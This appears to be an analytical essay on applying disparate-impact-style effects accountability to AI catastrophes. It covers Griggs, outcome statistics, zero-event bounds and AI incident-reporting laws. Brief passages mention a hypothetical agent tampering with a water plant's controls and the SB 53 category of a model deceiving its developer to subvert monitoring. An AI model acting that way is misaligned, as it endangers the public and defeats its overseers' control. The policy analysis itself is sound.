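# Can effects-based accountability work for AI catastrophes that have never occurred?

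## How disparate-impact law holds people to account for effects

Effects-based accountability holds a person or company answerable for the outcomes they produce, without proof that they intended those outcomes or broke a rule of conduct. The best-known example is disparate-impact law, a part of American antidiscrimination law. An employer can lose a lawsuit under it if a hiring test rejects one group far more often than another and the employer cannot justify using the test, even if nobody designed it to keep anyone out.

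Holding people to account for effects is appealing for artificial intelligence, where intentions are hard to find and the harm could be very large. The largest harms that lawmakers have in view are catastrophes, which laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) define by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. No AI system has caused one so far, so there are no statistics about outcomes, which disparate-impact law depends on. A regulator, court or auditor who wants to use the approach anyway has to find other evidence, and the first step is to understand what the original method does and what it needs.

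### Intent, conduct and effect

Accountability by intent depends on what the actor meant. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Accountability by conduct depends on whether the actor took the steps a duty required. A driver who runs a red light has broken a conduct rule even if the junction was empty. Negligence law is also mostly about conduct, because a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, although the victim must also have suffered harm. Accountability by effect depends on the harm caused. A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the neighbours' cracked walls, however carefully it worked.

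The intent standard is hard to apply to AI. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) observe that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using a program to do the act. Their first example is a language model that, when asked about a real person, lists crimes the person never committed. Asking whether the model acted with malice makes no sense, so a rule that requires malice would hold no one liable.

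Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose holding the people and companies behind the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care, strict liability or the very high duty that a fiduciary owes a client. Intent requirements are usually defended on the ground that people who fear being punished for innocent mistakes will stop saying and doing valuable things. Ayres and Balkin argue that this justifies protecting human speakers but not programs, which have no liberty to protect and don't fear lawsuits.

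This argument removes the need for intent, but it doesn't base liability on effects alone. In the defamation example, Ayres and Balkin would hold the model's designers liable if they were negligent in designing and training it, which is a judgment about conduct. The case for moving further towards effects rests on how hard it is to see inside these systems. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the people whose intent might count: those whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose the data and tested the system, and the users. The chapter contrasts these many possible sources of intent with the system's outcomes, which anyone can observe.

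*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts default without using race as an input. The model learns that people who shop at certain retailers, bank at certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. Because those facts track race in a segregated society, the model turns down applicants from one racial group more often than those from another. Nobody intended this disparity, and it is visible only in the results.

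Legislators seem to have reached a similar view. The Harvard Law Review chapter covers 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024 and sorts them by whether they prohibit a use of AI, regulate the process around it, restrict the inputs or test the outputs. Testing the outputs was the most common way of dealing with AI bias. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), however, still gives intent a role. It cites experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed their own strategies, and proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. If courts adopted this approach, there would be somewhat less pressure to judge AI by its effects.

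### Griggs v. Duke Power

The leading case on disparate impact is the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). It concerned Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station in Draper, North Carolina, which had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company discriminated openly, employing Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments.

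Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma for a first job in the better departments. When it dropped the colour bar in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect and banned employment discrimination, the company also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

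Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The lower courts found that the company had no discriminatory purpose in adopting the diploma and test requirements and applied them to white and Black workers alike. The court of appeals used an intent standard, so it let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not save a requirement that works as a "built-in headwind" against a minority and is unrelated to measuring ability to do the job.

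The Court's decision rested on two pieces of evidence. The first was the difference in effect. Burger cited census figures for North Carolina, where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, and an earlier case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same tests. The Dan River plant had only 14 Black employees, too few to supply reliable rates, so the Court used base rates (how often an outcome occurs in the relevant population) from elsewhere. The second was that white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. This small natural experiment suggested that the diploma did not matter for the work.

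### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991 as section 703(k) (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)). A case under this section has up to three steps.

First, the complaining worker must identify a specific employer practice and show that it causes unequal results between groups defined by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An overall imbalance in the workforce is not enough. That limit comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about an Alaska salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the better jobs went to white workers. The Supreme Court held that comparing those two groups proved nothing by itself. The workers had to compare the people in the better jobs with the people qualified for them, and identify the specific practice that produced the gap. Section 703(k) makes one exception, which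 lets the court treat a whole decision process as a single practice if the worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

Second, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer bears the burden of proof. The Court had put that burden on the worker in *Wards Cove*, but Congress reversed this part of the decision in 1991. An employer that shows its practice did not cause the gap does not have to justify the practice.

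Third, even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

An employer must justify a practice that has a disparate impact, and it is liable only if the justification fails or it turns down a better option. This is milder than the rule for dynamite, where no justification helps. The chance to justify the practice also makes the doctrine an interesting model for other fields, because a regulator can open an inquiry based on an effect without first deciding what the defendant should have done.

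### Working the numbers

Suppose 80 people from group A and 40 from group B take a hiring test, and 48 and 12 of them pass. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.5. The usual standard for that ratio is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so a ratio of 0.5 would generally count as such evidence.

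But the ratio takes no account of luck. Even a test on which both groups were equally likely to pass would produce some gap on any given day. The standard error measures how large such chance gaps tend to be. With *p* as the pass rate for everyone together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the sizes of the groups, it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here 60 of 120 people passed, so *p* is 0.5 and the standard error is about 0.097. The gap of 0.30 is therefore 3.1 standard errors. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this wide would occur about once in 500 tries. The result exceeds the benchmark of two or three standard deviations that courts often use, which the Supreme Court mentioned in *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about jury selection.

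Now take a smaller employer with the same pass rates.

| | 120 applicants | 20 applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A passes | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Group B passes | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.097 | 0.222 |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.1 | 1.35 |

The ratio is the same, so it fails the four-fifths rule by just as much, but the gap is only about 1.35 standard errors. The normal approximation is rough for groups this small. An exact count of the possible results gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the test treats both groups alike. We can therefore conclude very little about the test from this gap. With pass rates near 60% and 30%, each group needs about 22 people for the gap to reach two standard errors.

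### The quota objection

Critics have long argued that a rule of this kind pushes employers towards quotas. The fullest recent statement of this argument is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law from within the Justice Department. It argues that almost every job requirement has an uneven effect on some group. An employer that keeps such a requirement risks a lawsuit, and the surest way to avoid one is to equalise results across groups. Doing that means making decisions because of race, which Title VII forbids. On this reasoning, by making this the prudent course, the government indirectly causes discrimination that the Constitution bars it from practising itself.

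The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. The Office sees the case as showing that the threat of such a suit can lead an employer to discard results even without that evidence.

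Defenders reply that the statute already rules out quotas. Section 703(j) provides that nothing in Title VII requires preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race. In *When Machines Discriminate*, Chiraag Bains argues that disparate impact is entirely different from affirmative action, because a practice that serves an important interest stays lawful unless there is a less discriminatory way to design it. On his account, the doctrine gives AI developers a reason to test their systems for skewed results and fix the training data or the model, which should make the systems better at finding qualified people.

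I think much of this dispute depends on how hard the second step is. An employer that can keep a useful test by showing at reasonable cost that it works has little to gain from a quota. But if proving that takes an expensive study that courts may still reject, a quota becomes a cheap way to guard against liability.

The Office of Legal Counsel would remove the pressure by making the defence very easy. An employer would need to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, the two requirements that Duke Power lost over, are job-related. On the Office's reading, statistics about effects would serve only to "smoke out" hidden intent, and disparate-impact law would no longer hold employers to account for effects.

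The constitutional dispute over disparate-impact law is about race, so it would not arise for a regulator who applied the same method to deaths. The worry about incentives would still apply, because anyone held accountable for a number has a reason to improve the number, and some ways of improving it do nothing to reduce the harm.

### Where the doctrine stands

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", to reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that depend on it, and to explore ways for federal law to override state versions, as Banks and colleagues recount. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its rules for recipients of federal money. On 9 June 2026 the Office of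 Legal Counsel, responding to a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.

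The EEOC is also moving to stop collecting workforce data. Since 1966 it has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the demographic make-up of their workforce every year. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, reported that the commission voted 2–1 on 21 July to propose ending the requirement. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups answered that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The agency must consider public comments and issue a final rule before the requirement can end. If it ends, private plaintiffs will still be able to get an employer's records through a lawsuit, but the agency will find it harder to know which employers to investigate.

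Section 703(k) remains in force, because neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that workers may still bring their own claims, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that claims under state law remain available. One private suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, targets a company that sells software for screening job applicants.

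The Supreme Court is probably the greater danger to the doctrine. Congress had amended part of the Voting Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory results, but in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court held that this part imposes liability only where the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII read the same way. Banks and colleagues fear that the Court's insistence on colorblindness could threaten even voluntary efforts, such as a company choosing one model over another because it produces smaller racial gaps.

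### What the method needs

The method works only under certain conditions. There must be many repeated decisions, or the rates mean little, as with the employer that had 20 applicants. The plaintiff also needs the right comparison group; the choice of group was the problem in *Wards Cove*. Someone must have observed and recorded the outcomes, and the plaintiff must be able to identify a practice that produced the gap.

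A lender's AI model can satisfy all of these conditions, but an AI catastrophe fits them much less well. The model makes thousands of similar decisions about people in different groups, the lender knows whom it turned down, and the model is a practice that a court can examine.

Getting enough repeated cases is the smallest of the problems, because people use the leading models an enormous number of times a day. But those uses differ greatly, and developers replace their models every few months, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next.

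The comparison group is harder to find. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and none has caused a catastrophe. The ratio of one company's catastrophe rate to another's is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the four-fifths rule cannot be applied. There is also no otherwise similar society without the models to use as a comparison.

No AI catastrophes have been observed, and a few would not be enough for the usual statistical comparison. Suppose two developers' systems are used equally often, but one's cause some harm twice as often as the other's. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 uses and 1 in 2,000, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 24,000 uses of each. If the rates are 2 in a million and 1 in a million, it takes about 12 million uses of each. However rare the harm, the comparison takes about 24 harmful events from one developer and 12 from the other.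 A regulator who required this standard of proof for catastrophes would have to wait for about 36 catastrophes.

A regulator can point to a specific practice, such as releasing a model without a particular safeguard, much as the workers at Dan River could point to the diploma rule. However, the regulator cannot show from outcome data that the practice causes harm. In *Griggs*, census data connected the diploma rule to the exclusion of Black workers, but no comparable data connect a missing safeguard to deaths. At the start, the regulator has only a record of very many uses and no catastrophes, which puts an upper limit on the catastrophe rate without showing that the rate is acceptably low.

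## What a record with no catastrophes shows

How much a clean record should reassure a regulator depends on how often dangerous models would produce the same record by luck. That is simple to calculate when the record contains no events.

### The bound for zero events

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in each year of service, and one year's outcome has no influence on the next. The model gets through a single year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves

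(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

A model-year is one leading model in service for one year. Five developers with one leading model each would accumulate 20 model-years in four years. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 15% per model-year on the catastrophe rate, and the exact bound is 13.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per model-year would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 6,000 years for the same five developers.

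The 14% is an upper bound on the danger, not an estimate of it. A toaster brand with 20 catastrophe-free years would get the same bound, but people don't worry about toasters because they know how toasters work. Below 14%, the record provides very little evidence about how large the danger is.

| True catastrophe rate per model-year | Chance of 20 clean model-years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
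| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 14% | 5% |

A catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times lower than a rate of 1 in 100, but it makes the clean record only 1.2 times more likely.

The space shuttle had a record of about this length. Before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 flights could not show which estimate was right, because they ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%. At that rate, there is about a 70% chance of flying 24 missions without a loss.

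### Laplace's estimate and the pull of the prior

An insurer or a court may want a single number instead of a bound. The oldest method for producing one is Pierre-Simon Laplace's, which starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean years, Bayes' theorem gives each value a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of *p* under those weights is 1/(*n* + 2). For 20 clean model-years, the estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5% a year.

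The recipe in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without, so the estimate is 4.5% rather than zero only because of the imaginary catastrophe. Someone with different beliefs would add a different imaginary record. If that record has *a* catastrophes in *m* years, the estimate becomes *a*/(*m* + *n*).

| Starting belief about the yearly rate | Imaginary record | Estimate after 20 clean model-years |
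| --- | --- | --- |
| Every rate equally likely (Laplace) | 1 in 2 years | 4.5% |
| About 10%, loosely held | 1 in 10 years | 3.3% |
| About 10%, firmly held | 10 in 100 years | 8.3% |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.01% |

The firm pessimist's initial risk estimate was 1,000 times the optimist's. After 20 model-years without a catastrophe, it is still more than 800 times as high, although neither has made a mistake.

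Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what this means for software that people's lives depend on. They showed that if an observer starts from something like Laplace's ignorance and watches a program run for some time without failing, the observer should give it only even odds of running that long again without failing. The observer would have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

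A test shorter than the period a claim covers can support a strong claim only if the observer was already close to accepting it. In one example, a program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the engineers can test it for a thousand. A test with no failures would justify that conclusion only if they had given the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The result would raise their estimate by only four percentage points.

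### Very rare failures and the limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The most quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to check a similar standard by testing. It assumes a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000. An estimate of the failure rate based on that one failure would still be very uncertain.

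Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs, and extended each trend until it reached the required reliability. Even for the program that improved fastest, finding the last bug would have taken about 45,000 years.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked the same question about self-driving cars. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By the zero-event formula, self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Stronger claims need far more driving, though much less is needed when the claims are about injuries, which are about 70 times as common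 as deaths.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no worse than human drivers' (no events seen) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By September 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Over the first 220 million of those miles, Waymo (2026) counted 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. An independent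 study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo still publishes no comparison based on deaths alone, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. The 275-million-mile requirement also assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

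Waymo's record is an encouraging example of what outcome data can eventually show, but Waymo accumulated most of the miles while carrying passengers. It had to put the cars into service based on other evidence before it could collect the data that now support their use. It could also learn a lot from ordinary crashes, because a fatal crash has much in common with one that breaks a leg. It is less clear which everyday AI failures have that much in common with a catastrophe.

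### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The zero-event bound assumes that *p* stays the same, that the trials are independent and that past trials resemble future ones. These assumptions are roughly true of a fleet of cars driving in the same few cities, but doubtful for frontier AI.

Developers replace their models often, so most of any long record comes from models no longer in use. If only the past year's models count, the five developers have 5 clean model-years instead of 20, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 45%. Including the older years can make the bound too low if newer models are more dangerous. If the risk per model doubled every year for the four years of the record, the same 20 clean model-years would be compatible with a 47% chance of catastrophe per model in the fifth year.

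Waymo also pools miles across software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few for a useful comparison. It relies on a separate safety review to approve each new version. Pooling is reasonable when each version does the same job slightly better. But a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and those are the ones a regulator worries about.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using an engineering argument. Standard calculations of the mean time between failures assume a stable system made of parts with known failure rates. An AI model has no such parts, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how it makes decisions. The paper proposes that assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each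 estimate.

Independence fails because copies of a model are identical. A developer may run a million copies at once, and if each counted as a separate trial, one year without a catastrophe would lower the bound to 3 in a million. That count is reasonable for failures that depend on one user's unusual request. But if the danger reaches every copy at once, as a newly published trick for getting round the model's safeguards would, the million copies count as one trial, and the bound for *n* = 1 is 95%.

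Models from different developers may also fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. AI developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so clean records at five companies are probably weaker evidence than five independent clean records would be.

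The remaining assumption raises the reference-class problem. An analyst has to decide which past cases are of the same kind as the new one, and different choices give different rates. Under Laplace's rule, counting leading models gives 4.5%, while counting the 70 years since AI research began in 1956 gives 1/72, or 1.4%. An analyst who compares AI with hazardous industries would include the chemical industry, where the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and the record would then include a catastrophe.

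Littlewood and Strigini noticed this difficulty in ordinary software. They asked how similar building an automatic landing system for an aircraft is to building a system that passes the pilot's commands to the controls electronically. Answering that would require a measure of similarity between software products, and they found that none existed.

A developer's own history can prove little about the safety of its next model. If a company has released eight models safely and the observer had no prior opinion of its methods, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10% chance that the ninth will not be safe. That calculation assumes the ninth model resembles the first eight.

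In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Such extinction has no clear reference class, so the choice of one comes down to the analyst's intuition. The argument also applies to low estimates, because an analyst who cannot say which past cases resemble AI cannot use the absence of past catastrophes to show that the risk is low.

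### Records that only survivors can read

A record without catastrophes is even less trustworthy for the very worst ones, because nobody can look back on an event that left no one alive. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records therefore understate the frequency of events that can wipe out the observers.

Suppose an event of this kind has a probability *P* of happening during some long period, and observers survive it with probability *Q*. Among the possible histories that still have observers at the end, the share that include the event is

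*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the share of survivors with such an event in their past is about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of more than five on average. If *Q* is zero, survivors never find such an event in their past, however likely it was. If *Q* is 1, the share equals *P*, so there is no distortion.

Almost everyone would survive an incident that barely met the thresholds in frontier AI laws, so *Q* is practically 1, and people would know if one had happened. Observation selection therefore gives a regulator no reason to discount the absence of such incidents. It matters only for the possibility of human extinction.

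Even there, the argument has critics. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, survival may be evidence that the risk was low, because low-risk worlds are more likely to contain survivors. Philosophers still dispute whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it as given, and the soundness of this reasoning depends on the answer.

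Another reply is to test how large the distortion could be. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to conclude that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They also concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this bound much. AI has no record of comparable length. We can learn nothing about the risk of extinction from AI from a few years of survival if Ćirković and his co-authors are right, and only a little if their critics are.

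### The dispute over waiting for evidence

With 20 model-years and no catastrophes, a regulator cannot show that the catastrophe rate is above 1% a year, and a developer cannot show that it is below 1 in 10,000. A regulator who had to prove an elevated rate first, as a worker has to prove a disparity, would always lose, and so would a developer who had to prove a very low one. The policy dispute is largely about which side should bear the burden of proof.

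Some researchers want to see evidence of harm, or at least of marginal risk, before governments restrict AI. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for assessing it. The paper found too little research to say how much risk openly released models add in several areas of misuse. Asking for evidence of marginal risk fits effects-based accountability, because a harm that would have happened anyway is not an effect of the model.

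In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience rather than simply waiting. They want society to prepare to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can forecast well. One of their examples is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email usually looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would put the main defences in email filters and web browsers rather than in the model. They oppose trying to limit control of powerful AI to a few people or organisations, partly because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They think resilience is worth having whether or not the worst fears about AI are justified.

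Safety engineers have long used a similar strategy. Since nobody could prove that complex software was extremely reliable, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around it so that the software didn't have to be. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any additional reliability the plant needed.

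The argument for resilience is strongest for harms that build up gradually, so that people can notice them and adapt. It is weaker for a single incident that kills thousands before anyone has learned from a smaller one. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on their forecast that AI will spread through the economy slowly, over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to a high standard of proof. They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is skewed. Harms are easier to study if they can be readily measured or have happened before, so a demand for strong evidence leads governments to neglect unprecedented ones. AI companies also influence much of the research and choose what to disclose. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel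 industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that regulators begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

The tobacco comparison supports only part of the argument. By the mid-1960s, the tobacco industry was disputing a large body of data linking smoking to lung cancer, whereas there are no outcome data for AI catastrophes. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for proof while holding the relevant information, but it doesn't show that the proof would go against them.

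The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

The severity of the dilemma depends on what regulators count as evidence. If they count only a catastrophe and wait for one, their first proof of danger will be the harm that the policy was supposed to prevent. If they also accept evidence about dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards and smaller incidents, they can learn something earlier, though with some false alarms. Casper and his co-authors want governments to require more of this information, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour better monitoring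 of AI's uses and failures. They disagree mainly about how far a government should restrict AI while it collects that evidence.

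## Which events should trigger accountability

A legal duty needs a trigger, an event or measurement that makes it apply. For AI catastrophes, lawmakers can choose harm, a near miss or a hazard as the trigger.

Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) gets into the control system of a water treatment plant. If it changes the chemical dose and the water makes people ill, harm has occurred. If an engineer disconnects the agent before it changes anything, the event is a near miss, because a sequence that could have ended in catastrophe began but was interrupted. If the developer only finds in testing that its model could break into such a system, the finding reveals a hazard, a dangerous condition that has not yet led to any event.

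A harm trigger fits effects-based accountability best, but it comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe. A near-miss trigger depends on something the system did, so it keeps part of the link to outcomes. A hazard trigger gives the earliest warning, but it can bind a company whose system has affected nobody, which makes the duty look more like a conduct rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses what it calls an effects-based definition of "incident", which covers events that caused or could have caused real-world harm, so a dangerous condition alone would not count.

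The best trigger also depends on its legal consequence, since a trigger that would be too broad for imposing damages may be reasonable for requiring a report. In a Title VII case, a gap in pass rates only obliges the employer to justify its test. The AI incident laws passed so far require less, because a company only has to report a qualifying incident.

### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

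The four kinds of event that qualify include loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but these two count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also qualifies. The law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident, so this category seems to require harm on that scale.

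The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts even if no one is injured, but it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for events that already fit one of the four categories. If an agent nearly kills someone but the event fits none of them, the rule does not apply.

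According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), late amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident". The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

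New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), they shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes some harms to things other than people. The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they comply, adds reporting deadlines in days and includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

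| Law | Reportable event | Must someone die or suffer injury? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, if property damage is large enough | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | No | 15 days |
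| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health | Yes | 10 days for a death, 15 for other harm to health |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | No | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days |
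| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | No | 5 days |

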